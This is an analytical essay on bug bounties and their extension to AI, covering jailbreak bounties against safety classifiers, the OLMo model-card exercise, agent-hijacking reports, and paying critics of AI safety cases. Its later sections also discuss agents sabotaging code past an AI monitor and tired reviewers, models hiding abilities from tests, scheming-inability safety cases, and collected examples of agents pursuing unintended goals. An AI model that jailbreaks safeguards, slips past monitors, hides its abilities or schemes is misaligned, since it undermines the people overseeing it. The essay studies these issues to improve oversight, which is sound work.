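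Vendors have several reasons for wanting to keep flaws secret. Staff told Rivera Pérez and colleagues that publishing a flaw before there is a fix endangers customers, that an advisory can lead to hostile news stories, and that lawyers prefer to reveal as little as possible. Some vendors might also refuse to open a program if they couldn't control publication, and a secret program finds more flaws than no program.

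*Balancing Secrecy and Transparency in Bug Bounty Programs* (Telang and Hydari, 2025) accepts that bounties reduce uncoordinated publication, but warns that secrecy can delay patches, hide a product's quality, and leave users unaware of risks. It favors transparency with temporary secrecy. The customer-safety argument supports that position, since it justifies silence only until customers have had time to install the fix. Fear of bad press would justify permanent silence, but that would mainly benefit the vendor.

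The staff interviews support the worry about delay. One participant said that "the clock starts ticking" when an outsider reports a flaw, because the outsider may publish it. Another said that such flaws "become a must to fix", even when they disrupt other work. A promise never to disclose the flaw removes much of that pressure.

Competition for hunters probably won't persuade vendors to publish more reports. Eighteen of Akgul and colleagues' 24 interviewees learned from published reports, and hunters rated access to them as the third most useful platform feature. Yet they ranked a vendor's willingness to allow publication near the bottom of their reasons for choosing a program. Hunters benefit from other people's public reports but will still work for a vendor that keeps its reports secret. Many vendors publish reports anyway (Ahmed, Lee and Deokar, 2023, *Does Public Disclosure of Vulnerabilities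 Affect Hacker Participation in Bug Bounty Programs?*).

### People the studies didn't reach

Nearly all of these hunters had stayed in the field long enough for a researcher or platform to find them. The surveys mostly miss those who gave up after months of duplicate reports or unanswered messages, so they probably understate how much these problems drive people away. Even among the hunters in Bugcrowd's survey, who still used a bounty platform, 65% had at some point kept a flaw to themselves because they saw no clear way to report it.

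Akgul and colleagues' method also favored hunters with public reports. Hunters who worked only in private programs under non-disclosure terms would have had none, so they were less likely to get a message. The raters may therefore care more about publication than hunters in general do, which makes the low rank they gave it more striking. People who sell to exploit brokers had little reason to answer, and their absence probably makes hunters as a group look less interested in money than they are.

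A platform could reach some of the missing hunters by asking those whose accounts have been idle for a year why they stopped. It could then check their answers against its records of how many reports each hunter had sent and how many of them the vendors had rejected.

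## Paid flaw-finding on AI systems

In 2021 Twitter offered prizes to outsiders who could find bias in its image-cropping algorithm. The winner earned $3,500 for showing that the algorithm favored faces that looked slim, young and light-skinned. This was an early bounty for a flaw that could lead to unfair treatment even when everyone used the algorithm as intended.

Later programs have mostly targeted language models, which write text in reply to a prompt. Many pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its safeguards should have blocked. A 2024 exercise came closer to testing a safety claim, because it paid hunters to show that a model's documentation was wrong.

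### Correcting OLMo's documentation

In August 2024, people attending DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, had two days to find flaws in OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and sent 200 reports. The organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

The target was OLMo's model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. According to the card, OLMo supported all common uses of language models, while a separate filter called WildGuard prevented harmful ones. A flaw was any unexpected behavior outside "the defined intent and scope of the model design". A hunter therefore had to get a bad answer from OLMo and show that it contradicted the card.

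Under the rules, the judges had to decide whether a reported problem was important, was supported by the evidence and violated the documentation. The judges came from the Allen Institute and from UL Research Institutes, which worked with the Allen Institute on OLMo's safety. As in most software bounties, the vendor, here the Allen Institute, helped judge complaints about its own product, but volunteers took the hunters' side in discussions with the panel.

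The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so a hunter couldn't try something 100 times and show the panel only the five failures. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

### What the panel accepted

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The panel began with the quickest checks and sent most reports back at that stage because the flaw wasn't significant enough. The most common mistake was to submit a single example of a failure already known to be possible, when the panel wanted evidence that OLMo or its filter failed systematically.

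Many hunters were used to software, where one working attack proves that a flaw exists. To keep them interested, the panel introduced rewards on the first day of $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Hunters then sent so many single jailbreaks that the panel had stopped paying $50 for them by the end of the day.

One security engineer was frustrated when the panel at first refused submissions of single prompts, and again when it stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks. But the engineer kept talking to the panel and learned to build a systematic case. The engineer earned $2,350, or 32% of all the money paid, including two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues believe the engineer would have given up without the early $50 payments. That is a reason to pay beginners something, though it is based on one person's experience.

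The paper doesn't give the number of accepted reports, but the payments narrow the possible range. If the engineer's other $350 came from seven $50 rewards and nobody else won a bonus, the panel paid for between 20 and 110 reports, or 10% to 55% of the total. Payments averaged $37 per report submitted, not counting two days of work by the experts who judged the reports.

Some decisions required knowledge that a security team may not have. Panelists had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance, and they consulted legal experts about other reports. Whether an answer was harmful could also depend on why the user wanted it, and some material that is illegal or taboo in one country is acceptable in another. McGregor and colleagues recommend that vendors consider prohibiting any use for which they can't judge reports.

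The panel also found that the organizers had connected the filter to OLMo more permissively than expected, so many of the reports partly reflected the event's setup. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues want documentation to describe the whole system people use, not just the model inside it.

### What changed as a result

A hunter with a background in policy research noticed that the card's broad wording could be read as support for giving legal advice. OLMo gave such advice readily and sometimes got it wrong, so the panel changed the card to rule out that use. The Allen Institute had already ruled it out in another document, which the hunters had not received, so the hunter had also found a contradiction between the vendor's documents.

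This correction made the claim more accurate without changing the model. McGregor and colleagues argue that the correction makes harm much less likely among responsible users, and they point to lawyers who had filed court papers citing nonexistent cases generated by other language models. But a warning in a model card doesn't help lawyers who never read it. McGregor and colleagues also expected the jailbreak reports to improve the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard.

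Vendors usually describe a model as general-purpose and then exclude uses that turn out to be unsafe. McGregor and colleagues discuss an alternative in which a vendor lists only the uses it has evidence for and treats everything else as unsupported. A hunter would then have fewer claims to attack, but each one would be specific enough to test.

The organizers deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious for any model to meet. The exercise shows that outsiders can correct exaggerated documentation in two days, but it is weak evidence of how well they would find flaws in careful claims.

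### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic has used bounties to test its safety classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The claim being tested is that no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across a range of dangerous questions) gets past them. One universal jailbreak would refute this claim, so it is simpler to judge than the claims about OLMo.

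The first bounty was invitation-only. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it covered a prototype that blocked help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic followed it with a public demonstration limited to chemical weapons, and later with more invitation-only rounds:

| Trial | Hunters | Hours | Top reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | 183 active | over 3,000 | $15,000 | Nobody answered all ten questions with one jailbreak |
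| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 | about 3,700 | $20,000 | Four entrants answered all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Updated classifiers, May 2025 | Invited | — | $25,000 | Not announced with the terms |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | External | over 1,000 | — | No universal jailbreak |

The prototype had a perfect record, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The version in the public demonstration was much more practical, and it lasted five days before anyone got it to answer all eight questions.

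Anthropic announced prizes on the third day of the demonstration: $10,000 for the first entrant to answer every question and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to four winners, including $25,000 to two who had not qualified for either prize. The total comes to about $15 per hour of the hunters' combined time. The extra payments also made the winners' earnings depend less on how Anthropic classified their jailbreaks, which was a matter of judgment. For example, Anthropic considered one jailbreak borderline because the hunter had supplied parts of an answer.

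An automated grader decided whether each answer was detailed enough by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. The grader sometimes refused to grade, and Anthropic found that rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

Hunters had two advantages over real attackers. They learned immediately from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas an attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could respond to attacks. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week and might need only one answer.

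Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for the May round, which tested classifiers it had not yet released. It then moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports that 1,700 hours of testing on a later generation of classifiers, including 198,000 attempts, found one high-risk flaw and no universal jailbreak. It doesn't describe that work as a bounty.

The 2026 result comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is limited evidence. Even if every hour had the same chance of success, it rules out only a rate above about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours, at 95% confidence. The 3,000 hours spent on the prototype rule out a rate above one per 1,000 hours.

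Some testers also find more per hour than others, so a total of testing hours means little without knowing who spent them. SC Media reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak for single requests about software flaws within a few hours of testing Fable 5. After about two days it had extended the method to some tasks with several steps, but had not completed a long attack. The institute warned that its testing time doesn't measure how strong the safeguards are.

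### OpenAI's and Google's programs

OpenAI has run similar bounties for biological misuse. Its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first accepted applicant to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions about biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same reward for a single prompt but had only five questions.

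The number of questions affects what "universal" means. A jailbreak with an 80% chance of working on any one question would pass a five-question test 33% of the time and a ten-question test only 11% of the time. Two vendors that both report "no universal jailbreak" may therefore have set very different tests.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the biological bounty into a permanent private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. Hunters have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's announcements of these programs give the terms but no results, so they don't show whether the higher reward followed a success, a lack of interest or greater concern about the newer models.

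OpenAI also opened a public program for other safety problems in March 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), it covers leaks of the company's confidential information, ways around account restrictions, and attacks in which text hijacks an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf). It excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Requiring a specific fix makes reports easier to close, but it leaves out harmful behavior that nobody knows how to repair. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI's separate security bounty had rewarded 409 ordinary security flaws since April 2023. The safety program had no results to report when OpenAI announced it.

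Google's AI rewards program also has a narrow scope. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that Google divides prompt-based attacks into four categories, accepts three, and sends reports about prohibited content to a different channel. A hunter who gets a Google model to produce something dangerous may therefore find a real problem but not be eligible for a reward.

### Why AI flaws are harder to judge

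A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an attack that worked for the bounty hunter may fail for the vendor. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack agents to work at least half the time, but whether an attack meets that threshold can still depend on luck. An attack that works 40% of the time has a 37% chance of meeting it in ten attempts, but less than a 3% chance in 100. Vendors should therefore state how many attempts they will make as well as the success rate they require.

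A single failure also can't refute a claim about how often something fails. Suppose a vendor claims that its filter stops 95% of harmful requests, and a hunter tests 100 requests drawn at random from an agreed set. Five failures would match the claim, but 12 would be strong evidence against it, because a filter that stopped 95% would fail at least 12 times in only about 0.4% of such tests. If the hunter had instead tried 1,000 requests and submitted only the 12 failures, the filter would have done better than claimed. This is why OLMo's complete record of prompts was so useful. The vendor also has to say whether the 95% applies to ordinary requests or to people trying hard to get past the filter.

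Severity is another source of disagreement. On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but it had already suspended the model for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30. This is Anthropic's own account, but it shows how far two parties can differ over the severity of one finding. Software vendors can at least start from a shared severity scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System.

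Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating whatever its other scores. Anthropic can raise the calculated rating but can't lower it, which gives hunters some protection.

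The rating depends on the date, however. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Getting a model to find it just before then would have been rated serious, but doing so now would score zero because every scanner detects it. If rewards followed this scale, a hunter could receive less money because another AI developer released a better model while the report was waiting for triage.

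Finally, fixing the reported example may not remove its cause. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Another technique might still work, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

This makes duplicates hard to define. Wang and colleagues could merge Google's reports when several came from the same underlying problem. But if two differently worded jailbreaks both work because a model follows instructions too readily, a vendor could count them as one flaw and pay once, or pay for each prompt and get the flood that OLMo's $50 rewards produced. Paying for a demonstrated pattern of failure, as OLMo's panel did with its $500 rewards, is a reasonable compromise, but someone still has to decide which failures belong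 to the same pattern.

### When testing is for show

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker would. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that companies use the term for such different activities that readers can learn little from it about what was tested or what happened afterwards. They warn that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

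The programs described here differ in how well they answer that criticism. The Allen Institute published the changes to its model card, and Anthropic announced that bounty hunters had beaten its classifiers. OpenAI's biological bounty may be just as rigorous, but readers can't tell from its terms alone. A bounty also provides evidence only about the kinds of flaws it covers. A vendor can truthfully report that nobody won its prize for biological jailbreaks while users are being harmed in ways the bounty doesn't cover.

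### Permission to test and somewhere to report

Bounty hunters can test things the vendor didn't select for testing only if they can keep using the model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that the major companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Their evidence comes mostly from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out those who were deterred.

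They propose two commitments. The first is a legal safe harbor for AI safety research. Many software vendors offer a legal safe harbor, but at most AI companies it covered only traditional security testing. The second is a "technical safe harbor", under which a company wouldn't suspend people's accounts for good-faith research. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension.

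One objection to a safe harbor is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and Kapoor's group reply that protection would depend on following disclosure rules and the law, so attackers would gain nothing from it. That works better for lawsuits, which happen afterwards, than for suspensions, where a company has to decide quickly whether to let someone continue. The group also argues that a company shouldn't decide alone who acted in good faith, since it has an interest in silencing critics. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model safety research after reading an early draft of the group's paper. But a company's promise can't prevent criminal prosecution, which is a risk for hunters testing whether a model will produce illegal images.

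Reporting is a separate problem, because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and others, 2025) called for standard reports and a shared way to distribute them. The *FLARE-AI* team then compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Hunters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted details such as the exact model version and whether the hunter had used a website or another product.

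FLARE-AI is the team's own form, which hides questions that don't apply and can send one report to several developers and public databases. It should save hunters work and warn more of the affected companies. It could also make low-quality reports easier to send, since one submission would land in many queues. It doesn't settle who should pay for a flaw that several vendors share. A hunter could collect several rewards for one discovery if each vendor pays in full, or get nothing if each waits for another to pay.

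## What carries over to paying critics of AI safety claims

Software bounties work because security flaws usually meet four conditions: the hunter can demonstrate the flaw, someone else can easily check the demonstration, the vendor can tell the flaw apart from others, and an engineer can fix it. If a website shows one customer another's invoice, for example, the vendor can confirm the flaw in a minute and fix it within days. Flaws in some AI safety claims don't meet these conditions, and a larger reward doesn't change that.

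The closest measured cases are the OLMo exercise, jailbreak bounties, and a few projects that paid people to find mistakes in scientific papers. None paid for flaws in a complete safety argument, so any conclusion about such arguments is an inference.

### Four kinds of safety claim

The ratings in this table are judgments, not measurements, and the examples that follow are invented.

| Claim | Can a hunter demonstrate a flaw? | Is it cheap to check? | Can flaws be told apart? | Is there a fix? |
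|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system refuses a class of request | Yes, with one prompt | Usually | Often not | Partial |
| A failure rate is below a limit | Yes, with a large sample | Yes, if the sampling is sound | Yes | Improve the system or correct the figure |
| A test would have revealed a dangerous ability | Only if the model has the ability | Sometimes | Usually | Improve the test |
| The argument has no gap | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely | Often only a weaker claim |

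The closest case to a software flaw is a prompt that makes a chatbot do something its developer claims it refuses to do. Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot refuses to explain how to disable a hospital's gas alarms, and a bounty hunter sends a prompt that gets an explanation. The developer can run the prompt 20 times in a few minutes, and an engineer who knows the alarms might then need an hour to decide whether the instructions would work. Blocking that prompt may not fix the underlying weakness, but the prompt clearly shows that the claim was false.

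A claim about a failure rate costs much more to refute. Suppose a developer claims that its pharmacy assistant gives a wrong dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers, and the true rate is 2 in 1,000. A hunter who checks 10,000 answers should expect about 20 errors, instead of the 10 expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The hunter has an 84% chance of finding 16 or more errors, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the rate were 1 in 1,000. If a pharmacist needs a minute to check each answer, the search takes 167 hours and costs about $33,000 at $200 an hour.

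If the developer drew the questions itself and kept every answer, it has to check only the 20 or so errors, which takes little work. But few hunters would risk $33,000 of work on a claim that might be true, so the developer would probably have to pay for the sample. The result can also depend on a few disputed answers. If the true error rate were at the claimed limit, 20 or more errors would occur only about 0.3% of the time. If the judge decides that five of the doses were acceptable, 15 errors remain, and 15 or more would occur about 8% of the time, which is weak evidence against the claim.

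For the third kind, suppose a model solves three of 50 hacking tasks, and the developer claims that the test would have revealed any ability to break into a company's network. A hunter then gives the same model better tools, and it solves 30. Someone else can check this result by rerunning the tasks and making sure the hunter's tools didn't contain the answers. But if hunters try and fail, the model may still have the ability. A hunter may also object that the tasks don't resemble a real network, but can't prove it without attacking one. The developer could learn more by training a copy of the model to have the ability and hide it, then checking whether the test reveals the ability.

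The last kind is the hardest. Suppose a developer argues that its coding agent can't sabotage the company's software, because a second AI system flags suspicious changes and an engineer reviews each one. A hunter objects that tired engineers approve almost anything. To check this, someone would have to study how the engineers work, then decide whether the argument still holds if the reviewers are weaker. The developer might reply that other safeguards would catch the sabotage, and the hunter might answer that those safeguards rely on the same tired engineers.

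### When an argument can be checked, and when it can't

Readers can quickly confirm some gaps in arguments, including two that *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes. Six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers' counterexample was the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also found that DeepMind had labeled its evidence for the premise "threat modelling and examples" but had given no worked examples.

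It is harder to say how much the CrowdStrike example weakens the conclusion. DeepMind's paper didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers chose a definition that included losses above $1 billion. In other work DeepMind had described severe harm as significantly harming humanity, and the outage arguably falls short of that. Whether the counterexample succeeds depends on the definition, so a developer that wants useful criticism has to define its terms before it offers a reward.

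A single counterexample is strongest against a claim about every possible case. The Alignment Research Center ran a contest, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, for ways to make AI models answer honestly. It wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and for every method it had thought of, it could describe a situation in which that method would fail. Most safety arguments claim only that failure is unlikely, and one imagined failure doesn't refute that.

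Experts may not even agree on which objections are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 171 AI-written objections to the safety arguments for a car's cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had scored each objection from 0 to 2 on how well it identified the flaw, the place in the argument and the reason it mattered. The measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict:

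kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers' ratings of the reasons given for the cruise-control objections matched in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced 57%, so kappa was −0.02. The highest of the six kappas was 0.44. Kappa makes the disagreement look worse than it was, because both reviewers gave most objections the top score, which raises the agreement expected by chance. But they were rating only whether an objection was specific and reasonable, and deciding whether it is correct is presumably harder.

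Flaws are also hard to count. According to *Defeater Cards* (2026), one objection can affect several parts of a safety argument and set off further objections elsewhere, so three hunters who attack three steps may have found three flaws or one. A sound objection also doesn't always defeat the claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case with a table of unresolved objections, and warns against treating them as evidence that the case will fail. Many would defeat the case if it relied only on the AI system's lack of ability, but it also relies on safeguards.

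The need for a fix is the easiest condition to relax. A developer can respond to a good objection by narrowing or withdrawing its claim, as the Allen Institute did when it ruled out legal advice as a use for OLMo. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes a proposal to pay bounties for valuable information about problems that have no immediate fix.

### Which lessons carry over

Higher rewards should attract more of the rare, difficult objections, such as those that take weeks to develop, without increasing the total much. After Google raised its bug bounties in 2024, reports of top-tier flaws rose tenfold from a very small base. But this lesson carries over only partly, because critics of AI safety claims also have to predict how the judge will rule. If a critic expects the judge to accept only half of all correct objections, a $20,000 reward for a correct objection has an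 expected value of $10,000. Making verdicts more predictable could then be as effective as doubling the reward.

Money may also matter less to people who like finding mistakes. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) describes paying five people $200 each to look for errors in an unpublished psychology paper, with a donation to charity for each important error they found. The participants said the donations weren't a strong motivator, though they might have cared more about money they could keep.

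As in bug bounty programs, a few critics of safety claims will find most of the flaws. Findings were concentrated in every bounty program with data on individual hunters, and one engineer earned 32% of the money in the OLMo exercise. A developer may still do better with several critics than with one star. Laszka and colleagues cite an experiment in which none of 30 people found all seven flaws in a small web application, but a random 15 of them would together have found all seven about 95% of the time. The psychology project chose its five critics for different kinds of expertise, including statistics, research design and checking code. Reviewing a safety argument that combines hacking tests, statistics and office procedures probably requires a similar range of expertise.

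Unguided rewards also favor shallow objections to safety claims. OLMo's organizers saw this when they offered $50 for single prompts and had to stop within a day. The problem is probably worse with arguments, because some objections fit any argument. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives an example in which the AI model DeepSeek-R1 generated an objection to the safety case for Baidu's self-driving software. The objection was that the testing logs might not support two of the claims if the logs weren't comprehensive. That could be true of any logs, and someone has to read them to find out. A developer can shift this work to the hunter by requiring them to name a missing scenario and explain how it would change the conclusion.

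Public calls for criticism need staff and filters just as much as software bounties do, but the best filter, requiring proof that the organizers can run, works for only some claims. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) collected examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. It received 295 submissions in five weeks and paid $3,750 for nine of them. Hunters had to submit each example in a package that the organizers could run. An AI judge then read the logs, and people examined all the examples. The 3% that won prizes doesn't measure how many submissions were valid, because the organizers also wanted examples that were new and likely to spread online. Runnable proof suits the first three kinds of claim, but an objection to an argument usually has nothing to run, so an expert has to read it.

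Qualified reviewers are already scarce in science. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a paper unread because it had more submissions than its reviewers could handle. A developer that invited the public to critique its safety argument could also receive more critiques than the available experts could review.

The lesson that returns fall over time seems to carry over partly, but this is inference because nobody has tracked objections to one safety claim for years. A written argument has a limited number of steps, so hunters would probably find the easy objections within weeks. But a claim can become false even if nobody edits it. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold for a dangerous ability, the company assumes that models built before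 the next round of tests lack the ability too. Meanwhile, it is working to improve some of the skills that its safety argument depends on models lacking. A short bounty for each new model or major revision therefore makes more sense than a permanent one.

An unclaimed reward is weak evidence that there are no errors unless someone records how hard people searched, and this applies fully to AI safety claims. Arslan, in *Bug Bounty Program*, recalls that an open form for reporting errors in his research brought in one submission. That hardly proved the rest was correct. Longpre and colleagues found that many people who study AI flaws didn't know which reporting channels existed. If the claim is that a model refuses certain requests, logs of prompts and hours can show how much people tested it. Hours spent reading an argument are less informative, because a reader may have skipped the step that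 was wrong.

Paying for the search itself gives a better record of what was checked. Elson's *Pay researchers to spot errors in published papers* says the ERROR project pays reviewers a base fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check published papers, plus a bonus for mistakes they find. In its first completed review, the reviewer checked 10% of the studies the paper had surveyed, so readers know that 90% went unchecked. The paper's author then had trainees check the rest. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that they found more mistakes and made new ones. The author calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error without noticing, so even a complete check doesn't prove that no errors remain.

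### A budget for 200 submissions

The low cost of a software finding doesn't carry over at all to claims that only an expert can judge. Suppose a developer invites objections to a safety argument and gets 200, of which 10% are valid and new. An expert who costs $200 an hour spends four hours on each:

200 × 4 × $200 = $160,000

With 20 valid findings, screening costs $8,000 for each one, before rewards. The Pentagon pilot paid about $1,090 per valid finding, including rewards.

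All of these inputs are assumptions. Four hours lies within the 1.5 to 12 hours of work that curl's team spent on a report in 2025. Valid rates in related projects vary a lot. In the psychology project, the critics sent 107 reports, and a neutral arbiter counted 18 distinct important issues, or 17%. The organizers had picked those critics, so an open call would probably do worse. The table shows the screening cost per valid finding at different rates:

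| Valid rate, not counting duplicates | 1 hour each | 4 hours each | 12 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $6,700 | $26,700 | $80,000 |
| 10% | $2,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| 17% | $1,200 | $4,700 | $14,100 |
| 25% | $800 | $3,200 | $9,600 |

Rewards of $5,000 per valid finding would add $100,000 to the screening bill for the developer in the main example, bringing the total to $13,000 per valid finding. If experts disagree as often as those in Rohlinger and colleagues' data, it would be sensible to have two people read every submission, which would double the screening bill. AI safety funders have paid sums of this size before. The Alignment Research Center paid out $274,000 in its contest, which received 197 proposals, though those were proposed solutions, not criticisms.

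A quick first reading would save a lot of money. Suppose an expert spends half an hour on each submission and passes 60 of the 200 on for a full four hours, including 18 of the 20 valid ones. Screening then costs $68,000, or about $3,800 per valid finding. The developer saves $92,000 but loses two valid objections, which is $46,000 saved per objection lost. That is a good trade for a minor wording problem, but a terrible one if the lost objection would have stopped an unsafe release. This is a real risk because an unusual objection may be the easiest to dismiss in half an hour.

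The developer could also hire critics directly instead of issuing a public call. DeepMind's six outside reviewers each worked about a day a week for three months. That is roughly 620 hours, including the time they spent learning the method, or $125,000 at $200 an hour. A similar review would cost less than screening 200 submissions, and the developer would know which parts of the argument the reviewers had examined. The psychology project was far cheaper, at $1,660 for 18 issues, but only because its critics accepted $200 for up to three weeks' work and the total leaves out the arbiter's time. Nobody has compared hired reviewers and an open bounty on the same safety argument. For arguments, hiring looks like the better first step, and an open bounty could then catch what a small team missed.

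The value of a finding is even harder to estimate than its cost. Elson, Hussey and colleagues, in *ERЯOR*, argue that a full accounting of errors in science has to include better ideas that nobody pursued and later grants that build on flawed work. A similar accounting for AI would include every later release that relied on a faulty safety claim.

### When the developer judges its own case

An AI developer that rejects an objection avoids paying the reward and delaying its product. Software vendors have a similar conflict of interest, but a working attack is much harder to dismiss than an argument.

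The best way to settle whether a criticism counts is to let someone independent decide. In the psychology project, an arbiter read the authors' responses before ruling on each report. *Get your research project reviewed by the red team* (2020) quotes the project's rules, in which the organizers conceded that what counts as a critical problem is subjective and promised transparent decisions. The process worked well, and the authors delayed submitting their paper and began a new study. But they had volunteered for criticism, and an AI company with a launch date has much more to lose.

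Rules that keep judges independent also need to be enforced. Journals restrict editors from handling papers by people they have worked with, but Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies on collaborations* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 papers from two publishers broke these rules. Similar conflicts would be common in AI safety, because the field is small and the people best able to judge an argument have often worked for a developer or hope to. Publishing the judges' reasons, past employers and funding would help. Depositing the reward money in advance, as Ozment proposed for software, would also help.

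This reply is good enough for claims that a hunter can refute by demonstration, but for arguments it makes the verdict fairer without making it reliable. A bounty also can't force a developer to act on a verdict, so a company could release a model the day after an arbiter upholds an objection. Only a regulator, or a commitment that someone else can enforce, could prevent that.

### Access and secrecy

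Critics can't find errors in material they can't see. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* describes how a graduate student found a mistake in the spreadsheet behind an influential economics paper three years after publication. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* had neither a hazard analysis from the company nor a description of which teams would use the model, and they couldn't tell whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy it.

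If developers can choose whether to open their work to critics, the most careful ones will probably be the most willing. ERROR had sent almost 60 invitations when Elson described it, and 13 sets of authors had agreed. It now also pays authors whose work proves reliable. The payment encourages authors to take part but also gives them a reason to dispute every error.

Developers have good reasons for secrecy. A published test loses its value if later models train on the answers, and details of a biological safeguard could help an attacker. To keep a test secret, a developer can run hunters' methods on it and return the scores. To protect details of a safeguard, it can give vetted hunters access under a confidentiality agreement that expires, and let an outside body publish how many objections it upheld and how serious they were. This is the best arrangement available, but it isn't enough for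 public trust. People outside the agreement still can't check the verdict, and hunters who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to embarrass it.

### AI systems as critics

An AI system can write a thousand objections for a few dollars. A deposit deters bad ones only if the judge rarely accepts them. Suppose the reward is $5,000, the deposit is $500, and the judge mistakenly accepts 10% of worthless objections. The sender's average profit on a worthless objection is

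0.1 × $5,000 − 0.9 × $500 = $50

so sending a thousand of them earns about $50,000. A fake software exploit almost never passes a test, so software bounties are much less exposed to this.

Banning AI-written objections would be a mistake, however, because some of them will be right. *CoDefeater* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to look for weaknesses in safety cases, but that model is far weaker than those of late 2026, so the paper's results are a poor guide to what AI critics can do now. If AI critics improve as much as the AI scanners that examined curl's code, developers will have to deal with many good objections as well as many bad ones.

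The developer's best reply is to run AI critics itself before the bounty opens, publish their objections with its answers, and pay hunters only for what the AI critics missed. Hunters would then earn nothing for submitting objections that anyone could generate. But spending four hours on each of 171 objections, the number in Rohlinger and colleagues' data, would still cost the developer about $137,000.

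AI could cut that bill by judging the objections too, but there is no adequate way to do this yet. Rohlinger and colleagues built a classifier that matched human scores fairly well, with an average F1 (a measure of accuracy) of 0.84 out of 1. They trained it on objections that both reviewers had scored alike, so their result is weakest as evidence about disputed objections, which are the ones that take up the experts' time. A developer could test an AI judge on arguments with known gaps before trusting it with real ones, but people would first have to write those arguments and agree on where the gaps are.
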